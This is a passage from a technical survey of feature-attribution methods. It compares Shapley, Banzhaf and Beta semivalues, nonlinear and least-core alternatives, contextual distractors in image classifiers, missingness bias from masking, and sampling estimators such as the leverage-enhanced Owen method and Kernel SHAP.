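The proposition covers the worst case over all possible value functions. It requires only one pair of sets that the scores fail to separate, and it doesn't establish how often trained trees produce such cases. For instance, if every feature adds a fixed amount, any semivalue recovers those amounts and orders every pair of sets correctly. The proposition is therefore no evidence that semivalues rank features badly in typical models, and we need the experiments to test that.

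### Each weighting as a linear fit

The second proposition is about $D$ when $v$ is replaced by the additive fit described earlier, in which every feature adds a fixed amount. For each size $k$, the top $k$ features under a weighting then have the largest $D$ of any set of that size.

The difference between two features' scores shows which coalitions the fit matches most closely. For features $a$ and $b$ it is

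$$\phi_w(a) - \phi_w(b) = \sum_{S \not\ni a,b} u_{|S|+1}\,\big[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\})\big], \qquad u_s = \frac{w_s}{\binom{d-1}{s-1}} + \frac{w_{s+1}}{\binom{d-1}{s}}.$$

The number $u_s$ is also the weight of each coalition of size $s$ in the fit. With four features, the weights are:

| Weighting | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
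| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Beta(1,2) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley fit gives a coalition of one or three features twice the weight of a pair, while the Banzhaf fit weights them all equally. With only three features, both fits give every coalition of one or two features a weight of 1/2, so they always produce the same ranking.

If $v$ is close to additive, all these fits are similar, so the choice of weights matters little. Otherwise, each weighting makes the fit more accurate for some coalitions and less accurate for others. The coalitions that insertion and deletion use depend on the ranking itself, so no size weights can be chosen in advance to make the fit accurate for those coalitions in particular.

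### Optimizing the ranking directly

TreeGrad-Ranker searches for a set with a large $D$ instead of using the fit. Finding the best set is intractable in general, so Li and colleagues let each feature be present with probability $z_j$ and maximize $\frac{1}{2}[\bar v(z) - \bar v(1 - z)]$ by gradient ascent. The probabilities start at 1/2, and the algorithm clips them to $[0, 1]$ after each step. A feature's score is the average of its gradients over all steps.

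After one step, the scores are the Banzhaf values. Later steps put more weight on coalitions with a large $D$. If the search settles on a set $S$, a feature's later gradients are the average of what it adds to the other members of $S$ and what it adds to the other features outside $S$. The weight of a coalition then depends on which features it contains as well as on its size.

When no feature ever lowers the value, the search settles on the full set. The scores then approach $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_d)$, a semivalue with all its weight on the smallest and largest coalitions. In the three-feature game this gives (3, 3, 1), so features 1 and 2 remain tied.

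In the experiments, TreeGrad-Ranker clearly beat the other methods on insertion, even when the Beta weighting with the best insertion score was chosen from nine for each input. The results on deletion are weaker. Li and colleagues claim a significant gain on both measures in their abstract, but in the results section they call the method only "competitive" on deletion.

The search takes more computation than calculating Shapley values. It ran for 100 steps with two gradients each, 200 in total, whereas Shapley values for a tree of depth 40 need 20 gradients. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size, the scores had nearly converged after 10 steps, or 20 gradients, the same number that Shapley values need at that depth.

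### Fits that are not least squares

A second approach keeps the linear fit but measures its error differently. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution*, Li and colleagues choose the fixed amounts that minimize the sum of $|\text{error}|^p$ over all coalitions. With $p = 2$, the result is the Banzhaf value. A larger $p$ gives more influence to the coalitions that the fit matches worst, and $p = \infty$ minimizes the largest error.

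They tested this on 12 data sets, again with boosted models of five trees, and explained 100 inputs per model. For classification, they explained the model's raw score for a random class. They measured inclusion AUC, which is the insertion score times the number of features. The table shows five of the data sets, with the best of ten Beta weightings in the last column. Higher scores are better, but they can only be compared within a row.

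| Data set | Classes | $p=1.5$ | Banzhaf ($p=2$) | $p=5$ | $p=10$ | $p=\infty$ | Best Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 26 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 2.48 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 1.44 |
| Theorem proving | 6 | 30.72 | 31.52 | 33.50 | 33.68 | 31.97 | 30.56 |
| Jannis | 4 | 21.70 | 24.53 | 27.27 | 27.21 | 25.23 | 24.21 |
| Spam | 2 | 26.37 | 26.67 | 26.74 | 26.63 | 26.07 | 26.83 |
| Credit | 2 | 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.07 | 3.36 |

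A nonlinear method had the highest score on 10 of the 12 data sets, although it led by only 0.01 on the credit data. Six nonlinear methods were tested, compared with 11 linear ones, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the result. In a fairer comparison, between two fixed methods, $p = 5$ beat the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 data sets.

The Banzhaf value also scored above the best Beta weighting on 8 of the 12. In Kwon and Zou's simulation the largest coalitions gave the best ranking, but here a weighting that favours the middle sizes often beats Beta weightings that favour either end. The measure and the value function also differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the advantage of large coalitions in the simulation isn't general.

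Most of these gains come from data with more than two classes. Both the Banzhaf value and $p = 5$ beat the best Beta weighting on all six such data sets, but the best Beta weighting beat $p = 5$ on all four two-class data sets. When there are many classes, a randomly chosen one is usually a class that the model rejects, so the measure mostly rewards finding the few features that support that class. This may explain the pattern, though two-class and many-class data can differ in other ways.

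Li and colleagues also tested the egalitarian least core, a nonlinear method from game theory that scored highest on two data sets. It requires the features' scores to sum to the value of the full set and minimizes the largest amount by which any coalition's value exceeds the sum of its members' scores. If several solutions remain, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the three-feature game it gives (3, 2, 2), compared with (3, 3, 1) for the Shapley value. It is therefore an alternative to the Shapley value for someone who needs scores that add up to the prediction but doesn't need linearity.

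### What is lost without linearity

The nonlinear methods keep the null-player and monotonicity axioms and give interchangeable features equal scores. Without linearity, though, a boosted model's scores are no longer the sum of its trees' scores. Explaining why the model favours one class over another also takes a separate computation, because subtracting one class's scores from the other's no longer gives the answer. Li and colleagues argue that adding scores can mislead, and give an example where the Shapley order is best for each of two games but worst for their sum.

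Fits with $p$ other than 2 also bring back sampling error, because their scores are not linear. The exact algorithms handle one leaf at a time and add up the results, which works only if the scores are linear. On the six data sets with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues therefore fitted the nonlinear scores to a random sample of coalitions. For the jannis data, which has 54 features, they sampled 54,000 of about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ coalitions.

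TreeGrad-Ranker avoids sampling because its gradients are still sums over leaves. But with plain gradient ascent, its ranking can depend on the units of the output. Expressing a predicted price in cents instead of dollars multiplies every gradient by 100, which has the same effect on the search as making the step size 100 times larger. The same change would multiply all semivalue scores by 100 and leave their order unchanged.

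## Image regions that help in small coalitions and hurt in the full image

In the cases so far, coalition size mostly changed how much credit a feature received. For some image regions it changes the sign. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study regions that raise a classifier's score for a class when little else is visible and lower it when the rest of the image is there. They call a region $D$ a contextual distractor if

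$$v(N) - v(N \setminus D) \le -\gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where $N$ is the full set of image patches. The left side is the region's leave-one-out contribution, with all its patches counted as one feature. The definition puts no condition on smaller coalitions. If the region helps in most of those, its Shapley value can be positive even though the class would score higher without it.

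Here $v(S)$ is the network's logit for one class, the raw score before conversion to a probability. A fixed baseline colour replaces the patches absent from $S$.

### A red marker on dogs and cats

Nagarajan and colleagues first created a distractor by adding a red marker to every dog image, 30 per cent of the cat images and no bird images. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to classify the three animals. They then explained the cat logit for correctly classified cat images with a marker, dividing each image into a grid of 64 patches.

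For each image, they drew 2,000 coalitions of patches from outside the marker and sorted them by cat logit. They kept 100 images in which adding the marker raised the logit on average in the lowest fifth of coalitions and lowered it in the highest fifth. The average changes were +0.35 in the lowest fifth and −0.37 in the highest. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches, the corresponding changes were +0.92 and −1.33 on its own set of 100 images. Because they selected images that show this reversal, the figures measure how large it is where it occurs, but not how often it occurs.

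The marker's patches had an average Shapley value of +0.22 for ResNet-50 and +0.42 for the transformer, estimated from 100 random orders per image. A reader cannot tell from these scores that the marker lowers the cat logit once the cat is clearly visible.

The coalitions were sorted by logit, however, not by size. Each patch was included with probability 1/2, so nearly all the coalitions contained about half the patches. The reversal therefore shows that the marker's effect depends on how much evidence of a cat is visible, which usually increases with coalition size but is a different quantity.

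A higher cat logit also doesn't necessarily make "cat" more probable. If the three animals are equally common, 77 per cent of marked images show dogs and 23 per cent show cats, so the marker by itself should lower the probability of a cat from 33 to 23 per cent. The cat logit can still rise if the dog logit rises more. Explaining the cat logit minus the dog logit would separate the two effects.

### Moving weight to larger coalitions

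A second experiment varied coalition size directly, to test a lemma with a short proof. Count $D$ as one feature among $d$, and suppose that its average contribution $\Delta_j(D)$ never rises with $j$. Let $W_k = w_k + \dots + w_d$ be the total weight on size $k$ and above. Each $\Delta_j$ equals $\Delta_1$ plus the steps from one size to the next, so

$$\phi_w(D) = \Delta_1(D) + \sum_{k=2}^{d} W_k \big[\Delta_k(D) - \Delta_{k-1}(D)\big].$$

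Every bracket is zero or negative. Moving weight from smaller to larger coalitions raises some of the $W_k$ and lowers none, so the score cannot rise, and it falls if any raised $W_k$ multiplies a negative bracket. Raising $\beta$ or lowering $\alpha$ in the Beta weights shifts weight in this direction. The lemma does not determine whether the Shapley or the Banzhaf score is higher, because switching from Shapley to Banzhaf weights moves weight from both the smallest and the largest coalitions to mid-sized ones.

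To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues let each patch outside the marker enter the coalition with probability $p$ and averaged what the whole marker added. This is a semivalue whose distribution $\xi$ sits at the single point $p$. The table shows how the marker's score changed from its level at $p = 0.2$:

| Probability $p$ | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
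| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | −0.37 | −1.13 |
| 0.65 | −0.49 | −1.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −1.84 |

Going from Beta(4,1) to Beta(1,4) lowered the score by 0.65 for ResNet-50 and 1.26 for the transformer.

If the average contribution fell linearly as coalitions grew, the score would depend only on the average coalition size. Beta(4,1), Shapley and Beta(1,4) would then give the same scores as $p = 0.2$, $0.5$ and $0.8$, respectively. The scores match to within 0.05 for ResNet-50 but differ by up to 0.41 for the transformer, so the transformer's scores also depend on the shape of the weighting.

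Nagarajan and colleagues warn against taking the lemma as a reason to put all the weight on the largest coalitions. A region may give the class real support when little else is visible and become unhelpful only when more of the image is present. Extreme weight on large coalitions misses that support, and extreme weight on small ones misses the harm. Which loss is worse depends on the question. Someone checking whether a network has learned to associate flags with flagpoles needs the small coalitions, while someone asking what sustains one particular prediction needs the large ones. No single average can answer both questions, because a region that adds 1 at half of the sizes and subtracts 1 at the other half has the same Shapley value as a region with no effect at any size, although a plot of $\Delta_j$ against $j$ would distinguish them.

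### Fire on a stove, a flag on a pole

The same reversal occurs in ordinary photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues used Salient ImageNet, a data set in which crowd workers judged whether the visual features linked to each class were part of the main object. They took features that most workers placed outside the object, located them in correctly classified images, and divided each image into 49 patches. For each candidate region, they sampled coalitions with all sizes equally likely. They kept the region if its average contribution was positive in the 70 per cent of coalitions with the lowest logits and negative in the other 30 per cent, with the expected sign in at least 60 per cent of each group. This left 354 cases for ResNet-50 and 108 for the vision transformer.

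In one photograph of a stove, the distractor is the fire. Adding the fire to one sampled coalition lowered the stove logit by 1.19, from 9.00 to 7.81, but the Shapley values of the fire's patches sum to +3.60. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the American flag to a coalition lowered the flagpole logit by 2.82, from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag's Shapley total is +3.76.

The selection rule makes positive Shapley scores likely because the Shapley value samples all coalition sizes equally often, and the rule requires a positive average in 70 per cent of them. The rule also doesn't test the full image, so a region can pass without meeting the formal definition of a distractor.

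### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare these scores with the least core, which uses no size weights. A coalition's shortfall is its value minus the sum of its members' scores. The least core contains every division of the full set's value that minimizes the largest shortfall. The egalitarian least core from the comparison on decision trees is one of these divisions.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a game in which four useful features are worth 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors are worth 5 each. A coalition's value is the sum of its features' values, plus a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful features and neither distractor. The four useful features together are therefore worth 100, but all six are worth only 50.

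A distractor adds 5 to every coalition except the one containing only the four useful features, where it removes the bonus and lowers the value by a net 55. Its average contributions at sizes 1 to 6 are (5, 5, 5, 5, −7, 5), and its Shapley value is +3. Leave-one-out does even worse, giving +5, because the other distractor has already removed the bonus, much as a duplicate hides a useful feature's contribution.

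No Beta or Banzhaf weighting solves the problem. If every other feature enters with probability $t$, a distractor adds on average

$$5 - 60\,t^4(1-t),$$

which is lowest at $t = 0.8$ and still about +0.08 there. All these weightings average this expression over $t$, so all of them give each distractor a positive score. Counting the two distractors as one feature does help. The pair's contributions are (10, 10, 10, 10, −50), and its Shapley value is −2. The choice of which patches to group can therefore decide the sign, whatever the weights.

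The least core gives the pair of distractors a negative total score without requiring them to be grouped first. The useful features are worth 100 alone and the distractors 10, but there is only 50 to divide. The two groups' shortfalls must therefore add up to 60, and the larger shortfall is minimized when both are 30. This leaves the distractors with 10 − 30 = −20 in total. The least core doesn't determine how that total is split between them. Kera and colleagues show that a linear-programming solver returned +5 and −25, whereas two standard tie-breaking rules gave −10 to each.

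A similar argument applies to any region. Let $x(S)$ be the sum of the scores in $S$ and $\varepsilon^*$ the smallest achievable value of the largest shortfall. Since all the scores sum to $v(N)$,

$$x(D) = v(N) - x(N \setminus D) \le v(N) - v(N \setminus D) + \varepsilon^*.$$

A region's least-core score can exceed its leave-one-out contribution by at most $\varepsilon^*$. The same limit applies to the total score of any group of patches, so it also constrains the pair of distractors. If $\varepsilon^*$ is large, though, a distractor can still receive a positive score.

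On the photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues compared the distractors with 200 control regions per network. The controls had to affect the prediction without reversing sign. These are the average totals per region:

| Regions | Network | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| Distractors | Vision transformer | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
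| Controls | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Controls | Vision transformer | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The least core gave the distractors less credit, but the average stayed positive. The fire scored 0.85 and the flag 1.77.

These scores also don't test the limit above. With 49 patches there are too many coalitions to check, so Nagarajan and colleagues used only the full set, the empty set and a random sample in which each patch entered with probability 1/2. The limit depends on the coalition of all patches outside the region, which each random draw has about a 1 in $5 \times 10^{14}$ chance of producing. Kera and colleagues found in their own games that sampling makes harmful features harder to identify, even when useful ones remain easy to find. Including the missing coalition would take one more evaluation of the network per candidate region.

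### Predictions from mostly blank images

A second reason to distrust small coalitions is that a network trained on complete photographs may respond to the blank areas themselves, and the fire's positive contributions come largely from images in which most patches are blank. If the goal is to measure the information in the visible patches, any response to the blank areas is value-function error.

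Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and measured how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content, and they changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With 49 patches, the Shapley value puts 73 per cent of its weight on contributions measured with more than a quarter of the image missing. Beta(1,4) puts 30 per cent of its weight there, and Banzhaf puts almost all of it there.

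Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A network that correctly detected a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They found that the bias from masking depends strongly on the share of features masked. An attribution method would then credit or blame patches for a shift caused by the masking.

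The way absent pixels are filled can determine which coalition sizes appear informative. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explained a handwritten-digit classifier with two filling rules. When they filled absent pixels from other randomly chosen digits, the classifier made sensible predictions only for very large coalitions, and those supplied most of the Shapley value. With conditional averaging, far smaller coalitions were enough for sensible predictions. A finding that large coalitions carry the most signal is therefore worth checking with a better filling rule.

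The same doubt applies to the distractors. Nagarajan and colleagues filled absent patches with ImageNet's average colour, so part of the fire's support for "stove" in small coalitions could come from the model's response to the surrounding blank area. Repeating the experiment on a vision transformer doesn't rule this out, because they used the same fill colour.

### Removing patches, training with masks and filling the gaps

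A transformer offers a way around the problem, because one can delete a patch from its input instead of painting over it. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, a transformer usually kept its original prediction even after large parts of the image were deleted. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking but transformers still classify correctly after deletion. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a related method for models that combine images and text, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in handling of missing inputs may have made the bias worse for boosted trees on two medical data sets.

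Training with masks also helps. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with half the patches removed at random, and masking then changed its predictions much less often. If the original network can't be changed, a surrogate can learn from masked inputs instead. On the digits, Frye and colleagues measured how closely each estimate of $v(S)$ predicted the classifier's full output. The mean squared error was 0.045 with pixels from random digits, 0.026 with pixels from a generative model and 0.012 with a surrogate. Kwon and Zou also used a surrogate, so this problem affects their results less than those on the photographs. Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation, a linear correction of the logits with separate coefficients for each share of masked features. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did.

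The other reply is to fill the gaps with realistic content. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) hid random regions of photographs and averaged the probability that the network still gave to its original class. Of five filling methods, a diffusion model, which generates content to match the visible part of the image, kept this probability highest. The filling method mattered more than the number of regions, their shape or the network. The network still had an effect, since a ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images remained confident even when most of a photograph was hidden, while a standard ResNet-50 did not.

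*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four generators on images of seals, and two of them often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills. Realistic fills also reintroduce borrowed credit, because a generator that receives only the fire may add a stove around it, and the fire would then get credit for the stove. The filled image would look more like the training data, but the distractor's score in small coalitions could rise.

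Blücher and colleagues also compared coalition sizes on photographs divided into 25 regions. Their measure is in effect the insertion score minus the deletion score, with 0 for a random ranking. With hidden regions filled from the surrounding pixels, the Shapley value scored 0.47, leave-one-out 0.33 and the contribution of each region alone 0.25. The Shapley value still scored 0.40 when they calculated it by filling hidden regions with the average colour but tested it with the original filling method. In this comparison, using only the smallest coalitions did worst, but weighting all sizes equally, as the Shapley value does, beat using only the largest.

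## Feature importance by retraining: when the sampling plan sets the weights

Training a new model for every coalition avoids the need to fill in absent features. The value $v(S)$ is then the test accuracy of a model trained only on the features in $S$. The scores measure how useful each feature is to a learning method across the whole data set, not how one trained model arrived at one prediction.

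Each evaluation of $v$ now requires training a model. With 15 features there are 32,768 coalitions, and with 121 there are about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$, so which coalitions we evaluate matters far more than when each evaluation only runs an existing model.

### Dividing the draws among coalition sizes

Stratified sampling treats each coalition size separately. It draws $m_j$ random coalitions of $j-1$ other features, averages what feature $i$ adds to them, and combines the averages with the size weights. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) gives this estimator for equal weights. For any weights, if $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contributions across coalitions of size $j$, the estimate has variance

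$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}{m_j}.$$

For a fixed total number of draws $m$, the variance is lowest when $m_j$ is proportional to $w_j \sigma_j$, and it then equals $(\sum_j w_j\sigma_j)^2/m$. This rule is called Neyman allocation, and *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) also grouped coalitions by size and looked for the division of draws that gives the smallest error.

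Suppose three sizes need sampling and their standard deviations are 1, 2 and 5. With equal weights and 80 draws, the best division is 10, 20 and 50, which gives a variance of 0.089, compared with 0.125 for an equal split. If the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) instead, the products $w_j\sigma_j$ are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so the best division is close to equal. The best plan for one weighting can therefore give a higher variance than necessary for another. With the second set of weights, using 10, 20 and 50 draws would give a variance of 0.059, compared with 0.036 for the best division.

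*Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values* (2014) notes that nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game* (2019) uses a first round of draws to estimate them and a second round to apply the rule. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes adaptive schemes that keep updating the division of draws as results come in. With either approach, a first round with only a few draws per size can give misleading estimates. If a size gets two draws and they happen to agree, its estimated standard deviation is 0 and the rule assigns it no more draws. The standard deviations also differ between features, so a single plan for all features has to compromise.

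The smallest and largest coalition sizes need no sampling. Calculating $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_d$ exactly for every feature takes $2d+2$ training runs, including one for the empty set, or 244 runs with 121 features. Adding sizes 2 and 120 means training on every pair of features and every set that omits two features, which takes another 14,520 runs.

### The leverage-enhanced Owen method

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, designed a method to need few training runs. It starts from the formula behind TreeGrad-Shap, an average over the probability $t$ with which every other feature joins, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen derived in 1972. The method has seven steps, given here in the order in which a program needs them:

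1. Choose equally spaced values of $t$ from 0 to 1. The default is 11 values with fewer than 20 features and 21 otherwise.
2. At $t=0$ and $t=1$, calculate $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_d$ exactly. Divide a budget of $5d$ draws among the other values in proportion to $t(1-t)$. (With very few features the budget is smaller.)
3. Give each size the inverse of its number of coalitions, $1/\binom{d-1}{j-1}$. This has the same form as the leverage scores used in a regression method, Leverage SHAP.
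4. Multiply by the probability that exactly $j-1$ others join at this $t$. The number of coalitions cancels and leaves $t^{j-1}(1-t)^{d-j}$. Rescale these numbers to sum to 1 over the sizes, and call the results $\pi_j(t)$.
5. Split the draws for this $t$ among the sizes in proportion to $\pi_j(t)$, round down, and give the leftover draws to the sizes with the largest $\pi_j(t)$. If a size gets at least one draw and has no more than 100 coalitions, use them all. Otherwise pick coalitions of that size at random.
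6. Average the feature's contributions at this $t$, weighting each by the true probability of its coalition's size divided by $\pi_j(t)$.
7. Combine the averages with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for numerical integration that weights successive points 1, 4, 2, 4, …, 4, 1.

The program stores every value of $v$ it computes, so it trains each model for the smallest and largest coalitions only once, even though those coalitions recur for every feature and every $t$.

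### Why it does not estimate the Shapley value

The correction in step 6 would recover the Shapley value, apart from the error of Simpson's rule, if the number of coalitions used at each size were proportional to $\pi_j(t)$. Rounding and enumeration both prevent this. With 15 features and $t = 0.2$, a random coalition contains 2.8 other features on average, but the method assigns six of its seven draws at this $t$ to the empty coalition, one to coalitions of one other feature, and none to larger coalitions. Step 5 then replaces the single draw of a one-feature coalition with all 14 coalitions of that size.

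The correction factor in step 6 is proportional to the number of coalitions of the size. If the method uses $n_{jk}$ coalitions of size $j$ at the $k$-th value of $t$, the share of that size in the average is

$$q_{jk} = \frac{n_{jk}\binom{d-1}{j-1}}{\sum_{l} n_{lk}\binom{d-1}{l-1}}.$$

In the example, the two shares are in the ratio $1 \times 1$ to $14 \times 14$, so $\Delta_2$ contributes 99.5 per cent of the estimate at $t = 0.2$. Its correct share is 15 per cent.

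With $a_k$ for the Simpson weights, rescaled to sum to 1, the total weight on size $j$ is $A_j = \sum_k a_k q_{jk}$. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] = \sum_{j=1}^{d} A_j\,\Delta_j(i).$$

The proof is short. All coalitions of one size have the same correction factor, so the estimate at each $t$ is a weighted average of one mean per size. Each of these means equals $\Delta_j$ if the method uses every coalition, and equals $\Delta_j$ on average if it draws them at random. The numbers $n_{jk}$ depend only on the settings, never on $v$, so the shares are fixed in advance. The $A_j$ are therefore fixed, non-negative and sum to 1, which makes the expected score a semivalue. The draws at different sizes and different $t$ are independent, so the variance is

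$$\sum_k a_k^2 \sum_{j \text{ sampled}} \frac{q_{jk}^2\,\sigma_j^2}{n_{jk}}.$$

Here is how the published formulas distribute the weight with 15 features and the default settings:

| Sizes | Owen method | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 | about 33% | 13% |
| 2, 3, 13 and 14 | about 57% | 27% |
| 4 to 12 | about 10% | 60% |

With 121 features, the tilt toward the smallest and largest coalitions is stronger. Sizes 1 to 11 and 111 to 121 get about 97 per cent of the weight, compared with 18 per cent under the Shapley value. The scores are also noisier, because even the coalitions of one other feature number 120, which exceeds the limit of 100. At most values of $t$, one to four random coalitions carry over four-fifths of the weight.

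A larger budget changes what the score measures as well as how accurate it is. If, at some $t$, every size had enough draws for full enumeration, each size's share would be proportional to the square of its number of coalitions. With 15 features, the three middle sizes would together get 74 per cent. Someone who doubles the budget to check whether a ranking is stable would be comparing two different semivalues.

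If each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, the method returns the right scores whichever coalitions it draws. Accuracy after retraining rarely works this way because features overlap.

### Deletion tests with retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first has 437 samples of a building material with 15 features, and the outcome is compressive strength. The second has 30,718 people with 11 features, and the outcome is whether their income exceeds $50,000. The third has 2,215 US communities with 121 features, and the outcome is the rate of violent crime. For each data set they used LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, and TabM, a neural network for tabular data. The value function was $R^2$, the share of variance explained, for the two numerical outcomes, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for income.

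To score a ranking, they removed the top feature, retrained the model, removed the next feature, and so on. The result is the sum of the successive drops in performance, with the $i$-th drop multiplied by $0.8^{i-1}$, so higher is better. (For income they measured these drops in accuracy, not F1.)

Several of the comparison methods are exact weightings under other names. The "centre of the imputation set" adds the same constant to every $\Delta_1$, so it ranks features by the value each has on its own. The "least-squares prenucleolus" ranks them by the Banzhaf value. An "exponential kernel" gives the same ranking as the semivalue in which every other feature joins the coalition with probability 2/3.

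| Data and model | Feature alone | Shapley | Banzhaf | Joining probability 2/3 | Owen method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, LightGBM | 0.3521 | 0.5320 | 0.5289 | 0.4593 | 0.5319 |
| Strength, TabM | 0.3837 | 0.4912 | 0.4934 | 0.4957 | 0.4925 |
| Income, LightGBM | 0.0609 | 0.0700 | 0.0702 | 0.0703 | 0.0732 |
| Income, TabM | 0.0425 | 0.0543 | 0.0531 | 0.0561 | 0.0543 |

The exact Shapley ranking scored highest in only one of these four settings, strength with LightGBM. The Owen method led on income with LightGBM. Two versions of ShapG, which restricts coalitions to features that are neighbours in a correlation graph, led in the other two.

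The four middle columns involve no sampling of coalitions, so they compare the weightings directly. Using only the smallest coalitions was worst in every setting. The weighting that favours larger coalitions did slightly better than the Shapley value in three settings and much worse in the fourth. The scores have no standard errors, and a gap of 0.002 could come from the randomness of retraining. The test also favours weightings that emphasize large coalitions, since for the strength data the first drop is exactly the top-ranked feature's leave-one-out contribution. Ranking by $\Delta_d$ alone would maximize that first drop, but this method was not tested.

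The savings in time are clearer. On the strength data, the Owen method took 15 seconds with LightGBM and 4.3 minutes with TabM, compared with 11.6 minutes and 197 minutes for the exact Shapley values. On the income data, the Owen method was three to four times faster than exact computation. With LightGBM on the strength data, it also ranked the same seven features highest, in the same order as the Shapley value did, although it gives the middle coalition sizes a sixth of their Shapley weight. The middle sizes evidently had little effect on the order in that case.

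Exact computation is impossible on the crime data. The Owen method scored 0.2014 with LightGBM in 5 minutes and 0.2409 with TabM in 28 minutes. ShapG scored 0.2033 with LightGBM in 78 minutes and 0.2378 with TabM in 14 hours. With TabM, though, ranking features by the value of each one alone scored 0.2319 in about a minute, so the weighting that takes the least compute gave most of the benefit.

### Keeping the score separate from the sampling

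The weights $w_j$ define the score. The probabilities $\pi_j$ with which a program samples the sizes are a separate choice and should affect only the accuracy of the estimate. With importance weighting, the program draws size $j$ with probability $\pi_j$ and multiplies the sampled contribution by $w_j/\pi_j$. The average then estimates $\sum_j w_j \Delta_j$ for any $\pi$ that gives every size with positive weight a chance of being drawn. The Owen method uses such factors but never draws some sizes, an omission the factors cannot correct.

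Reweighting adds variance, which grows with the square of $w_j/\pi_j$. Suppose someone with 100 features samples coalitions with all sizes equally likely, as suits the Shapley value, then reweights the draws to get Banzhaf values. If the contributions average 0 and vary equally at every size, this takes about 5.7 times as many draws as sampling the sizes with their Banzhaf weights. Converting Banzhaf samples to Shapley values is hopeless, because fair coin tosses almost never produce the empty coalition, and its contribution would need a factor of about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Even with 24 players the factor is about 350,000, and *One Sample Fits All* shows the error jumping when such a coalition turns up.

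Stratified sampling avoids these factors by keeping a separate average for each size and multiplying it by $w_j$, which is at most 1. A size with few draws and a large weight still adds a lot of variance, but no single draw can overwhelm the rest.

### Kernel SHAP and leverage sampling

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method from the original SHAP paper, estimates Shapley values by regression. It finds the additive function that best fits $v$, subject to the scores summing to the value of the full set. With the right weight on each coalition, fitting all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP solves the same problem on a sample of coalitions, in which a coalition has size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$.

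Leverage SHAP differs from Kernel SHAP only in how it samples coalitions. A coalition's leverage score measures how much its value can influence the fit. The score equals $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so sampling by this score makes all sizes equally likely. Kernel SHAP concentrates on very small and very large coalitions, while leverage sampling covers the sizes nearly uniformly (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026, *RelShap*). With 100 features, Kernel SHAP takes about 20 per cent of its draws from sizes 1 and 99 together and 0.4 per cent from size 50, while leverage sampling takes about 1 per cent from each size. The regression corrects for this difference, so both methods estimate the same Shapley values. The Owen method uses the leverage formula but does not correct for the sizes it skips.

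Both methods give exact answers for an additive $v$ once the sampled coalitions determine the fit. For other games, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, derive a simple approximation to the mean squared error. They prove that it is reliable with on the order of $d \log^4 d$ evaluations for Kernel SHAP and $d \log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP.

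### Fitting a function and correcting it

The regression-adjusted method of Witter and colleagues works for any size weights. It uses linearity, which lets one split the score into two parts:

$$\phi(v) = \phi(f) + \phi(v - f).$$

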